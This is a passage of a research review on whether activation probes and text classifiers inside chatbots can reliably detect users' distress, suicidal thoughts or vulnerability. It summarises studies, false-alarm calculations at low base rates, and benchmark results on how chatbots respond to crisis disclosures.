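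In all four models, the best layer was the last or second-to-last. The self-harm direction also changed with depth. Directions from the first third of the network had average cosine similarities of only 0.14 to 0.38 with those from the last third, so a developer can't reuse a direction from an early layer in a late one.

In Gemma-3-4B, a single direction also lost much of the signal. When the researchers projected each post onto the mean-difference direction, the two groups were 0.71 standard deviations apart on X-Sensitive and 1.18 apart on SH-Detection. If the scores in each group are normally distributed with the same spread, those gaps correspond to AUROCs of about 0.69 and 0.80, compared with 0.82 and 0.97 for the full probe. Gemma's information about self-harm seems to be spread over many directions, so an alarm that measured only one would miss much of it.

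*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar et al., 2026) reused both collections and added 1,504 posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts. A classifier assigned the Reddit posts labels including loneliness, self-hate and the feeling of being a burden. Goel and colleagues warn that these labels describe a post's content and don't establish the writer's clinical state.

They also computed a direction from ordinary harmful and harmless requests, none of them about suicide, and used it to predict which disclosures of suicidal thoughts a model would refuse to engage with. The AUROC was 0.73 to 0.90 for Phi-4-mini and 0.88 to 0.93 for Llama-3.1-8B. In chats with models like these, a self-harm probe that reads the last token before the reply could partly be detecting a refusal the model is about to give. The probe might then stop working if the developer trained the model to refuse less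 often.

### Symptoms of depression without a patient

Clinicians' labels are more informed than ordinary annotators', but they can still describe a text rather than a person. In *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) built three directions in Gemma-3-27B, for mood, bodily symptoms such as poor sleep, and suicidality. They used 51 short symptom descriptions from diagnostic manuals and questionnaires, and two psychiatrists agreed on the category of each.

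The three directions were almost parallel, because texts about one symptom resemble texts about the others. The researchers corrected for this by estimating how much each direction contributes after accounting for the other two. They tested the result on 423 passages from a memoir of depression, a clinical handbook and Reddit. On each scale, the passages with the matching label had the highest median score.

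But the scores can't be compared across scales. These are the medians for the test passages:

| Label of the passage | Mood score | Bodily score | Suicidality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | −0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| Bodily symptoms | −0.64 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Suicidality | −0.74 | 0.34 | 1.40 |

Suicidality has the highest score in every row, so a developer who took the highest score as the diagnosis would classify a typical passage about low mood or bad sleep as suicidal. The mood and suicidality passages may also differ on the suicidality scale partly because they came from different sources. All 141 mood passages came from the two books, whereas 106 of the 141 suicidality passages came from Reddit.

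A combined "depression" direction separated the 423 passages from descriptions of happy moments with an AUROC of 0.79. Zhu and colleagues say the direction isn't reliable enough to classify single passages. The happy moment with the highest depression score was about a sore throat that had cleared up.

Before the tests, the researchers had another model rewrite every passage in the third person, changing "I" to "they", so that the directions wouldn't pick up differences in style. As a result, the study can't show whether a direction distinguishes a depressed user from one writing an essay about depression. Many of the handbook's sentences also describe patients in general rather than a particular person.

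### When the writer supplies the answer

In *Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations*, Soni, Chitale and colleagues (2025) came closer to studying the distress of real people. They used activations from several older language models to predict distress scores for 1,837 essays that 180 crowd workers had written in response to news articles. The scores ranged from 1 to 7 and were based on the writers' ratings of their own reactions, on a psychological scale with items such as how upset or troubled they felt.

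The best predictions for single essays correlated at 0.70 with the writers' scores, which is strong for a self-reported feeling and accounts for about half of the variation. The researchers put all of each writer's essays in either the training data or the test data, so the method could not succeed by recognising a writer.

The probe could still have succeeded by recognising which article an essay was about. Most people who read about a famine will be more upset than people who read about a tax reform, and the researchers did not report keeping essays about the same article on one side of the train/test split. A fair test would measure whether the activations predict which of two readers of the *same* article was more upset. The study also did not compare the probe with a baseline that uses only the essays' wording. Finally, the distress was a reaction to other people's misfortunes, and people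 may write quite differently when they are distressed about their own lives.

One of the models, HaRT, maintains a vector for each author and updates it as it reads more of that author's writing. On its own, this vector predicted distress in an essay with a correlation of only 0.40, while the average of the activations over all the essay's tokens reached 0.63 in the same version of HaRT. In BERT, however, the first token predicted distress better than the average did, and in GPT-2 the last token was slightly better. A probe that reads only one token may still miss information that is spread through a message.

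In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues collected more than 33,000 Reddit posts in which people named their own feelings, with phrases such as "I feel panicked". They hid the emotion word and asked 14 language models to fill it in, using the writer's own word as the correct answer. The study tested the models' answers and did not use a probe.

GPT-4o found the writer's exact word 31 per cent of the time, or 36 per cent when it was given four similar posts with their answers. An exact match is a strict standard with 251 possible words, so the researchers also converted each word into a profile of eight basic emotions and two sentiments. GPT-4o's profile matched the writer's completely in 39 per cent of cases without examples and 44 per cent with them. RoBERTa, a far smaller model trained to fill in missing words, did almost as well as GPT-4o did without examples.

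The models tended to understate how strong a feeling was, giving "angry" instead of "furious" and "afraid" instead of "terrified". A system that flags distress has to detect that difference. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may do better.

It is also unclear how many of the mismatches were mistakes. Three experts on emotion read 213 posts for which GPT-4o's word had a different profile from the writer's, without knowing which word was the model's. By majority vote, they preferred the model's word for 97 posts and the writer's for 89. All three chose the same option for only 36 per cent of the posts, and their agreement was 0.21 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

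Writers' own words for their feelings are also limited as labels. The researchers could only collect posts by people who were willing to name a feeling, so someone who hides their despair, or has never put it into words, would not appear in the data. The labels work best for people whose feelings are easiest to detect without a probe, since a monitor can read "I feel panicked" in the text.

### Repeatable is not the same as right

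Companies already use language models to score customers' emotions without asking the customers. In *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026) checked whether such scores are stable. They divided 15 call-centre calls, totalling 52 minutes, into 552 segments. Three audio-capable models (GPT-4o audio and two versions of Gemini Flash) scored every segment four times on many measures, from anger to engagement.

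The researchers measured stability with the intraclass correlation, which compares the differences between segments with the differences between repeated scores for the same segment:

stability of one score = (B − W) / (B + 3W)

The stability of a single score is (B − W) / (B + 3W), where B is the variation between segments, W is the variation between repeats, and the 3 comes from having four repeats. If B = 9 and W = 1, this gives 8/12, or 0.67. The stability of the average of the four scores is (B − W) / B, which gives 8/9, or 0.89. Averaging can therefore make an unstable measure look stable, but a system that responds during a call may have time for only one score.

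Only 31 of 213 measures met the study's criteria. Measures of emotion were among the least stable. Their single-score stability averaged 0.50 in Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.45 in the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.78 in GPT-4o audio. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, every other group of measures averaged at least 0.85, so the model's scores were not unstable in general.

A probe would do very well on this test because it gives the same message the same score every time, apart from tiny rounding differences. But a repeatable score can still be wrong. Nobody asked the callers how they felt, and the study compared the models only with themselves and with each other. Even if the models agreed completely, they could all be making the same mistake, such as classifying a regional accent as irritation.

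A more demanding test of a probe's stability would keep the user's situation the same and change how they describe it. Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui (2026), in *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions*, ran a similar test on the replies of seven small models. They wrote 653 mental health messages in six versions each, including one that presented the concern as a formal record and one that asked the model to act as a supporter. The version affected how far the models read hidden feelings into the same concern.

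They also trained probes on five of the versions and tested them on the sixth. The probes' balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, was about 0.72 to 0.83. The probes predicted what kind of reply the model gave, so they don't measure how a user felt. Word counts also explained a substantial part of their success. The same design would be a good way to test probes for distress, because a probe that worked on all six versions could not depend on one way of talking about a problem.

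### The job and the bridges

In a well-known example of masked distress, a user tells a chatbot they have just lost their job, then asks about tall bridges nearby. Most people who read both sentences suspect a suicide risk. Neither sentence names a feeling, and each is ordinary by itself. Many people ask chatbots for practical help after losing a job, and tourists often ask about bridges.

Simple word counts can't capture this, because they add up a separate weight for each word or short phrase. Suppose that losing a job adds 1.5 to such a classifier's score and tall bridges add 0.5. Before conversion to probabilities, the scores for four versions of the message might be:

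| | Asks about tall bridges | Asks about museums |
|---|---|---|
| Has lost a job | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Has found a job | −2.5 | −3.0 |

The question about bridges adds 0.5 to the score in both rows. If the model represented the combined meaning of the two sentences, the question would add much more after a job loss. For example, if a probe gave the first message a score of 1.0 and the other three the same scores as in the table, the question would add 2.5 after a lost job and 0.5 after a new one. The difference, 2.0, is the part that the separate sentences can't explain. It is always zero for a classifier that only adds up word scores. Researchers could compute this difference for hundreds of such sets of four messages, with different losses and questions, and learn more about masked distress than from another collection of openly suicidal posts.

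Some evidence suggests that a probe would pass. Claude's emotion readings rose with the dose of Tylenol when the rest of the message stayed the same, so its activations can combine a fact with its context. The bridge message is harder because the model has to connect two facts that the user hasn't connected.

Even a probe that passed this test would not show what the user intends. An engineer who has lost their job and wants to photograph bridges could send the same words. At most, the probe could indicate that this combination is more worrying than either part alone, which might justify a gentle question but not a conclusion about intent.

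People often express suicidal thoughts through metaphor and indirect remarks. *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (2025) found that eight widely used models had serious difficulty recognising such thoughts, though those models are now far behind the best ones. Poor answers also don't show what the activations contain, since a model might represent a hint internally without mentioning it.

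*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) uses ten simulated users, each with a level of suicide risk, from none to immediate, and a separate level of openness about it. Researchers could borrow this design to test whether a probe detects risk or only disclosure, by training it on the open users and testing it on the guarded ones. They would need more than ten users, because four levels of risk and three of openness make 12 combinations. As in TalkTuner's role-played conversations, the simulated users may also leave hints that real people would not.

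### The missing probe of vulnerability

No published probe appears to target a user's vulnerability, dependence on a chatbot or delusional beliefs. Some probes detect things that contribute to vulnerability, such as youth or a low income, but none combines them into an estimate of how easily a person could come to harm.

*How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) may be the nearest attempt to detect vulnerability with a probe. It trained probes to detect whether persuasion succeeded in a conversation and whether a person scored high or low on each of five personality traits. Being easy to persuade is only one form of vulnerability, and someone who is lonely, ill or in debt may be vulnerable even if they are hard to persuade. Successful persuasion also isn't always a sign of harm, since people can change their minds because they heard a good argument.

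Work on delusions has relied on text rather than model activations. *Automated Detection and Classification of Delusion-related Content in Naturalistic Audio Diaries* (2026) uses language models to label delusions and emotions separately. In one sample entry, the speaker believes God has chosen them to save humanity, but the emotion label is empty, so a distress detector would miss this person. *AI Psychosis* (2026) also scores delusional language, turn by turn.

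Training a probe for dependence raises a different problem. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) simulates users who believe they are in a relationship with the chatbot, and makes the belief more prominent as their distress rises. That suits a study of how chatbots respond, but a probe trained on these conversations couldn't tell dependence from distress, because the two always increase together. Users can be dependent without being distressed, like the lonely user in the table, who is content.

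To build a dataset that could test such a probe, researchers would first recruit real people who agree to share months of their chatbot conversations. At random moments in those conversations, they would use a short questionnaire to ask participants how distressed they are, whether they have anyone else to turn to, and how they would feel if the chatbot were unavailable for a week. These moments would have to include routine tasks, such as spreadsheet requests, as well as personal disclosures.

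Self-report would be enough to measure distress and perhaps loneliness. For mania and delusions, clinicians would have to interview some of the participants, because someone certain they were chosen to save humanity won't report that belief as a symptom. For vulnerability, researchers would also have to follow participants over time and record harms such as lost savings or broken friendships. A single harm wouldn't prove that someone had been vulnerable, because severe trouble can harm people who aren't especially vulnerable. Researchers would have to compare people who faced similar troubles and see who was harmed more.

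Researchers would also need to match the wording of requests. They could look for pairs of participants who asked for almost the same thing, such as a budget until payday, but reported very different states. These pairs would show how much the model had learned from the earlier conversation. For each pair, the researchers would compare the probe with a wording baseline and with a strong model asked "How is this person doing?", both given the same conversation history.

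The dataset would have to be large. If one participant in 100 were at serious risk, researchers would need 10,000 participants to find 100 of them. If a probe detected 80 of those 100, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true positive rate would run from about 72 to 88 per cent. The researchers would also have to help anyone who reported a wish to die immediately, and that help would change the outcome that the probe was supposed to predict.

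## How reliable an internal distress alarm would be

The fourth premise is that a distress signal is accurate enough for everyday use, where very few users are in crisis. Nobody appears to have published a test of a distress probe on ordinary chatbot traffic. The best evidence comes from probes for related targets and from a mental health chatbot whose makers compared its text-based alarm with clinicians' judgements.

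### A probe for high-stakes conversations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) ran the nearest test of a distress alarm in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect "high-stakes" interactions, where the text suggests that significant harm could follow. This target is closer to vulnerability than to distress, since a calm request for medical advice can be high-stakes.

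GPT-4o wrote the training messages in pairs. In one pair, someone from a coastal town pleads for help against a chemical plant dumping waste, and an anxious teacher asks how to revive interest in a school composting project. The researchers had asked for a vulnerable tone in both messages, so a probe could not use tone to tell them apart. This is a sensible way to train an alarm for danger, but an alarm for distress might have to rely on tone, which this training makes useless as a cue.

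An attention probe performed best in early tests. It gives each token a score for how high-stakes it is and a weight for how much that score counts, then uses a sigmoid function to turn the weighted average into a probability. For example, if "evicted" scored 3 with a weight of 0.6 and "budget" scored −1 with a weight of 0.4, the average would be 1.4 and the probability 0.80. A probe that read only the last token consistently performed badly, probably because the evidence is spread over the whole message.

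The researchers tested the probes on six outside collections, including doctor–patient conversations, attempts to get harmful help from chatbots, and social media posts about mental health. GPT-4o labelled the texts, and the researchers dropped the ambiguous ones and kept equal numbers of high- and low-stakes texts, which made the task easier than real traffic would be. The attention probe's AUROC averaged 0.916, compared with more than 0.99 on messages GPT-4o had written. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.929 when asked to judge the stakes directly.

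A classifier based on word statistics did far worse than the probe on the outside datasets, so the probe had learned more than the vocabulary of its training data.

The probe's main advantage is that it needs little computation. It multiplies each activation vector of 8,192 numbers by two sets of weights, which takes about 2 × 8,192 = 16,384 arithmetic operations per token. A separate monitor with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations per token, roughly a million times as many. This comparison leaves out the computation that produces the activations, which is fair only if the chatbot has already computed them to write its reply.

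The probe is weaker than its average score implies at the low false positive rates an alarm needs. With a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of low-stakes texts, the best probe caught 43 per cent of the high-stakes ones and the best language-model monitor caught 55 per cent. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that neither the probes nor most of the monitors could work alone where false alarms directly affect users.

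The researchers found some causes of the probe's errors by writing test messages by hand. The probe flagged a user who had collected a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", and stopped when the researchers deleted "emergency". Its score could also fall when a dangerous request followed a harmless one, such as a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona. A user who mentions an eviction before asking for a budget might get a low score for the same reason.

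### The result on mental health posts

Relative to the other methods, the probes did worst on the collection closest to distress, a set of 540 social media posts. They scored below every language-model monitor, including small ones, except that one probe design beat a fine-tuned model with 1 billion parameters. McKenzie and colleagues plotted these scores but did not give the exact numbers, and wrote that they did not know why the probes did so badly.

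The probes often raised false alarms on very short posts with no context, such as "What's the schedule?" They also flagged longer posts about depression that contained polite or hopeful phrases. In one such post, the writer says that depression makes them want to kill themselves, then describes a way of venting and thanks people for reading.

The study counts that last flag as a mistake because GPT-4o had labelled the post low-stakes, though many people would want a distress alarm to catch it. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o's high or low label on 92 per cent of a sample from this collection, but the labels rate stakes rather than distress. The result is therefore a warning that a probe can do well on average and still fail on mental health, but it is a poor estimate of how often a probe built to detect distress would be wrong.

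McKenzie and colleagues also found that training a probe on as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where it will run can noticeably improve it. With more such examples, the probes outperformed Llama-3.3-70B's own judgements. The researchers had not set aside any mental health posts for this training, so nobody knows how much of the gap it would have closed.

### What newer probes have changed

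By late 2026, probes could outperform text monitors in at least one field. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe built to detect users seeking help with cyberattacks. The probe updates a small running memory at every token, so a score can reflect earlier messages as well as the current one. Alfano, Stein and colleagues trained it on more than a million labelled passages from long working sessions.

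With a threshold meant to flag 1 per cent of harmless sessions, the probe caught 80.2 per cent of harmful sessions and wrongly flagged 0.98 per cent of harmless ones. The best of three language-model monitors caught 73.3 per cent and wrongly flagged 1.33 per cent. That monitor was a general-purpose model that judged each passage once, while the probe was specialised for this task.

On isolated requests, all three text monitors did better than the probe at low false positive rates. At the same setting as before, the probe caught 67.6 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of harmless ones. One monitor caught 62.2 per cent of harmful requests but wrongly flagged only 0.27 per cent of harmless ones. This matters for detecting distress because people may reveal a crisis in a single short message.

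The probe also did better on synthetic sessions than on real deployment sessions. It caught 92.1 per cent of the harmful synthetic sessions with 0.21 per cent false alarms, and 72.7 per cent of the harmful real ones with 1.32 per cent. A distress probe would probably show a similar gap, and its developers would have less to train on, because computer attacks can be simulated in large numbers but examples of real despair can only come from real users.

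### False alarms when crises are rare

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often the company's users show signs of three kinds of trouble. The last column applies those rates to the 800 million weekly users given in the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
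|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The groups overlap, so the rows can't be added together. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change substantially. They also leave out anyone whose crisis OpenAI's detection methods missed.

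Precision, the share of flags that are real cases, depends on the base rate r as well as on the detector's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR):

precision = (r × TPR) / (r × TPR + (1 − r) × FPR)

At a base rate of 0.15 per cent, a million users would include 1,500 real cases. A detector with the high-stakes probe's figures would catch 43 per cent of them, or 645 people. It would also flag 1 per cent of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people. Only 645 of its 10,630 alarms would be correct, a precision of about 6 per cent, with more than 15 false alarms for every correct one. Across 800 million users, that would come to about 8 million false alarms a week and 684,000 missed cases.

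The table repeats the calculation for other detectors. All the error rates come from tests on targets other than suicidal planning, so the results show how the calculation works but don't predict how a distress alarm would perform.

| Detector, per million users | Cases found (of 1,500) | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes probe | 645 | 9,985 | 6% |
| Best monitor in the same study | 825 | 9,985 | 8% |
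| Cyber-misuse probe from 2026 | 1,203 | 9,785 | 11% |

The newest probe finds almost twice as many cases as the high-stakes probe, but its precision is still low because its false positive rate is about the same. For half of its flags to be correct, that rate would have to fall to 0.12 per cent while the probe still found 80 per cent of cases.

The calculation also assumes that the detector makes one decision per user per week. If it checked 20 conversations per user, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18 per cent. About 182,000 people per million would get a false alarm in a week. Real errors would cluster, because someone who writes crime novels might set off the alarm every day while most people never do. The total would still be well above 9,985.

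An alarm for distress in general would be more precise, because distress must be more common than suicidal planning, though OpenAI gives no rate for it. If 5 per cent of users were distressed, the same error rates would give 21,500 correct flags and 9,500 false ones, a precision of 69 per cent. But most of those flags would then be for people who are upset but in no danger.

### Adding a second stage

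A developer can send the first detector's flags to a slower, more accurate one. Suppose this second stage keeps 90 per cent of the correct flags and 1 per cent of the false ones. Of the 645 people correctly flagged, about 581 remain, along with 100 of the 9,985 false alarms. Precision rises from 6 to 85 per cent, but the system finds only 39 per cent of the 1,500 cases, because the second stage drops some correct flags and can't recover anyone the first one missed.

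These second-stage rates are invented, and the calculation treats the two detectors' errors as independent. But a novelist's draft of a suicide scene could easily trigger a false alarm in both. If the second stage kept 20 per cent of the false alarms instead of 1 per cent, about 2,000 would remain and precision would be only 23 per cent.

The developer could find more people by lowering the first threshold. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a first filter could run at a false positive rate of 20 to 40 per cent if its flags only trigger further analysis. If a probe caught 90 per cent of cases with a false positive rate of 20 per cent, the second stage described above would leave 1,215 correct flags and 1,997 false ones. The system would find 81 per cent of cases, and 38 per cent of its flags would be correct, but the expensive second stage would have to check about a fifth of all users.

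There is good evidence that two stages can work better than one. McKenzie and colleagues found that averaging a probe's score with a language model's often gave better results than either alone, even when the language model was the weaker of the two, which suggests the two make partly different errors. But they sent the texts with scores nearest the median to the second stage, which makes sense only when half the texts are real cases. In ordinary traffic, the median message is a routine request, such as help with a recipe or a spreadsheet, and the researchers say they wouldn't recommend this rule for a deployed system.

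*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule better suited to rare cases. A probe for cyber misuse classifies a case when its score is very low or very high, and a language model classifies the cases in between. The evaluation counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. With errors weighted this way, one combination of probe and language model did better than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. A developer of a distress alarm would also have to choose such a weight, and might accept far more false alarms if the only consequence were a gentler reply.

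### Twenty thousand real conversations

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from real use. It tests the two-stage text classifier that serves as the alarm in Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. The first stage turns each message into numbers that represent its meaning and flags anything that might concern suicide or self-harm. A language model then checks each flag, and if it confirms one, a banner with crisis resources appears on the screen. The classifier has no access to the chatbot's activations.

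The researchers sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share their data for research. A separate language model, the "judge", read each conversation four times. When the judge flagged possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the classifier had not, two psychologists read the conversation.

| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
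| Judge's flags needed for review | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Also detected by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed as suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed, with no crisis resources given | 3 | 0 |

The classifier therefore missed 80 confirmed cases. In 77 of them, the chatbot gave the user crisis resources. The other three all involved self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous "SH" at the end of the conversation. In another, the chatbot got the user to promise to contact someone but gave no hotline. In the third, it talked the user out of self-harm without offering resources, and the user later said the urge had gone.

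Stamatis and colleagues report that the chatbot failed to give resources in 3 of the 800 conversations the judge flagged, or 0.38 per cent. But many of those 800 were not real cases. Among the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed, the chatbot failed in 3, or 3.75 per cent.

The classifier's own true positive rate is harder to work out, because nobody checked its 456 detections. If all were correct, the classifier caught 456 of the 536 cases (85 per cent) among the conversations the judge flagged. Any false alarms among the 456 would lower that figure.

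To check for cases that both systems had missed, psychologists also read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing either system's verdict. They found six cases, and the chatbot had given crisis resources in all of them. The judge had also flagged all six, along with five conversations that were not cases, so its precision was 55 per cent (6 of 11). With only six cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the judge's true positive rate is wide, from 54 to 100 per cent.

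The precision of 55 per cent also depends on how common real cases are among Ash's users. About 1 per cent of the sampled conversations were real cases, compared with 0.15 per cent of weekly users in OpenAI's estimate. At that lower rate, a judge with the same error rates would find all 1,500 cases per million but raise about 8,400 false alarms, so its precision would fall to 15 per cent.

Real users also wrote in ways that test authors might not think of. One invented a code in which shapes and symbols stood for suicidal thoughts or self-harm scars, and colours for the level of risk, with red meaning "about to do it". When the user later wrote only in this code, the classifier did not flag the messages, but the chatbot interpreted them correctly and gave crisis resources. By contrast, two of the four published test sets the researchers ran were so easy that Ash and the general-purpose models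 all scored close to 100 per cent.

The coded messages are a good reason to read activations. The chatbot must have used the earlier explanation of the code to interpret them, so a probe on its activations might have detected the danger that the separate classifier missed. A text classifier that read the whole conversation might also have detected it.

Four of the six authors work for the company that makes Ash, and people who share their conversations for research may differ from those who don't. Still, this test is much harder than any a distress probe has faced.

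### Activations or text

Most developers would be choosing between a probe and a classifier that reads the text. The probe needs less arithmetic, but running it during live conversations still takes some time and hardware. In Alfano and colleagues' tests with 64 simultaneous users, a probe that shared the chatbot's processors cut output by 4.8 per cent and raised the typical wait for the first word from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor reduced the loss of output to 0.6 per cent.

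A probe can also react before the reply begins. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents free software that runs probes inside live systems, either inline or asynchronously. An inline probe can stop the reply before the next token appears, while an asynchronous one scores the conversation in the background without causing any delay. Speed is essential for blocking instructions for a cyberattack. A helpline banner could appear two seconds late and do as much good, but an alarm meant to change the reply has to finish before the reply begins.

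A probe that averages its scores over tokens can miss distress in a long conversation, as happened with the evicted tenant's one desperate message among the spreadsheet questions. Using the highest score instead avoids this dilution, but each extra token is another chance for a stray high score that could set off a false alarm.

Kramár and colleagues found both problems in prompts padded with up to a million tokens of computer code. An attention probe trained on short prompts missed 10 per cent of short attacks but 88 per cent of those in long prompts. A probe that used the highest scores missed none of the long attacks, but it flagged 82 per cent of harmless long prompts. Another design, which averaged scores over ten tokens at a time and took the highest average, missed 3 per cent and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent. A small version of Gemini, used to monitor the text itself, missed 55 per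 cent of the long attacks.

A probe's weights fit the activations of one model, so updating the chatbot to a new model requires a new probe. A separate text classifier doesn't have this problem. McKenzie and colleagues needed at most two hours on a single processor to train a probe once they had the activations. It is harder to run the old labelled conversations through the new model, set a new threshold and check it on real traffic. If a small error in the threshold raised the false positive rate from 1 to 2 per cent, the precision of 6 per cent calculated above would fall to 3 per cent. Companies that build their products on another firm's model often can't read its activations.

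There is little evidence on how well an alarm would work across languages. McKenzie and colleagues' training messages were in English, French, German and Hindi, and a probe trained on one language worked about as well on the others. But GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and it may express fear in much the same way in every language. People use idioms, and some avoid naming despair directly. Good labels are also hard to get. On a set of messages where cultural background often mattered, human reviewers agreed with each other about the stakes only 58 per cent of the time.

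Averages can also hide large differences between groups of users. If half of all cases were men and half women, a detector that caught 60 per cent of the women and 26 per cent of the men would still have a true positive rate of 43 per cent. McKenzie and colleagues report no error rates by age, gender or dialect. These rates may differ, because slang and emojis strongly affected the mood probe on Llama-3.2-3B, and people differ in how much they use either. A text classifier could have the same bias. Testing for it takes a lot of data, because at a base rate of 0.15 per cent, finding 100 real cases in a group that makes up a tenth of users would mean checking about 670,000 people.

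### What developers use

No developer appears to have said publicly that it uses activation probes to detect users' distress, but several use or have built them to detect misuse. Google uses probes to detect cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini, according to Kramár and colleagues. Alfano and colleagues also cite misuse probes from Anthropic, OpenAI and the interpretability company Goodfire. The technology for an internal distress alarm therefore exists, and the obstacles are getting labels, testing the alarm and deciding to build one.

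The distress systems that companies do describe seem to work from text. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* (December 2025) describes a small AI model that scans conversations on Claude.ai for signs of suicide or self-harm, and a flag brings up a banner with local helplines. The classifier is deliberately broad, and Anthropic's protocol for these cases says it also reacts when users ask how to help someone else or write fiction about suicide. Those flags would count as errors in a test of whether the *user* is in danger, but they do little harm if the only result is a banner.

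In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some conversations to a slower reasoning model when its systems detected "signs of acute distress", according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). The company did not explain how the detection works. It has written that it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases.

Outside tests of these systems mostly use explicit signs of distress. Common Sense Media (2026), which reviews media and technology for families, tested Claude with accounts representing teenagers. Claude offered crisis resources when the testers signalled a crisis, and kept to its position when they pushed back or changed the subject. Such tests can't measure how often a system misses a distressed user who only hints at it, or how often it flags a user who is fine. Anthropic and OpenAI publish neither rate for their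 detectors, so nobody outside the companies can calculate what share of their flags are correct.

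## Whether recognising distress leads to a protective response

Accurately detecting a user's distress benefits them only if it leads to help, and the fifth premise is that it does. Almost all the evidence is behavioural. Researchers write messages as if from people in crisis, or collect real ones, and grade the chatbots' replies. Chatbots often recognise a crisis but leave out some of the help they should give, though people disagree about what that help should be.

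### DistressBench

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Scale AI, is the most detailed test. It examines how 25 models reply to users who disclose suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 English conversations, covering 23 kinds of situation. The user sends one message in 299 of them and three in nearly all the others.

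Each conversation has its own checklist of 6 to 20 criteria, each weighted from 1 to 20 by its importance in that situation. A language model drafted most of the checklists from clinicians' notes. The clinicians then reworded 88.5 per cent of the drafted criteria and added 1,731 new ones. Three other language models judge whether the chatbot's final reply meets each criterion, and the majority decides. Their chance-corrected agreement with individual clinicians was 0.73, compared with 0.64 among the clinicians.

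score = weight of the criteria met / total weight

Suppose a reply is scored on a checklist, with 20 points for recognising suicidal thoughts, 15 for asking whether the user is safe now, 15 for naming a crisis line and 10 for avoiding blame. A reply that does everything except name the crisis line scores 45 out of 60, or 75 per cent.

The best model, Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4 per cent, and the median model scored 71.4 per cent. Replies that clinicians had edited or written with access to the checklist scored 98.7 per cent, so the criteria can be met. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the three judges, scored lowest at 41.2 per cent. Apparently a model can be good at checking replies for the right steps even if it often leaves them out of its own.

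| What the criteria cover | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Identifying the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Actionable resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.3% | 84.6% |

Models scored well on criteria that only required them to avoid saying something harmful, and worse on criteria that required them to take some action. The very low score for disclaimers matters less than it seems, because the drafting instructions required a disclaimer criterion in every checklist, even when the situation didn't call for a disclaimer. Scores barely rose with urgency, from 70.0 per cent when the user was planning self-harm to 71.9 per cent when they were acting on it.

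Rein and colleagues' main finding is the *recognition-action gap*. They took the replies that met every criterion for identifying the crisis and counted how many missed at least one resource action, such as naming a suitable service:

12,824 / 36,337 = 35.3%

The rate was 15.9 per cent for the best model and 69.6 per cent for the worst. The measure is strict, because a single omission is enough for a reply to count towards the rate. A model that met each of two resource criteria 80 per cent of the time, independently, would miss at least one in 36 per cent of its replies.

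The researchers examined 200 randomly chosen gap conversations. In 82 per cent, the final reply still offered some route to human help, and in 5.5 per cent the model never offered one. If that sample is typical, models offered no human help in about 2 per cent of the conversations where they recognised a crisis (0.055 × 0.353). Most of the gap therefore consists of incomplete or generic guidance. In 21 per cent of the longer conversations in the sample, the model had mentioned a route to help earlier but left it out of the final reply, which is the only one the judges score.

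Incomplete recognition was also common. The 25 models produced about 53,500 replies to conversations with both kinds of criteria, and about 32 per cent of those replies missed at least one identification criterion. The gap excludes these replies.

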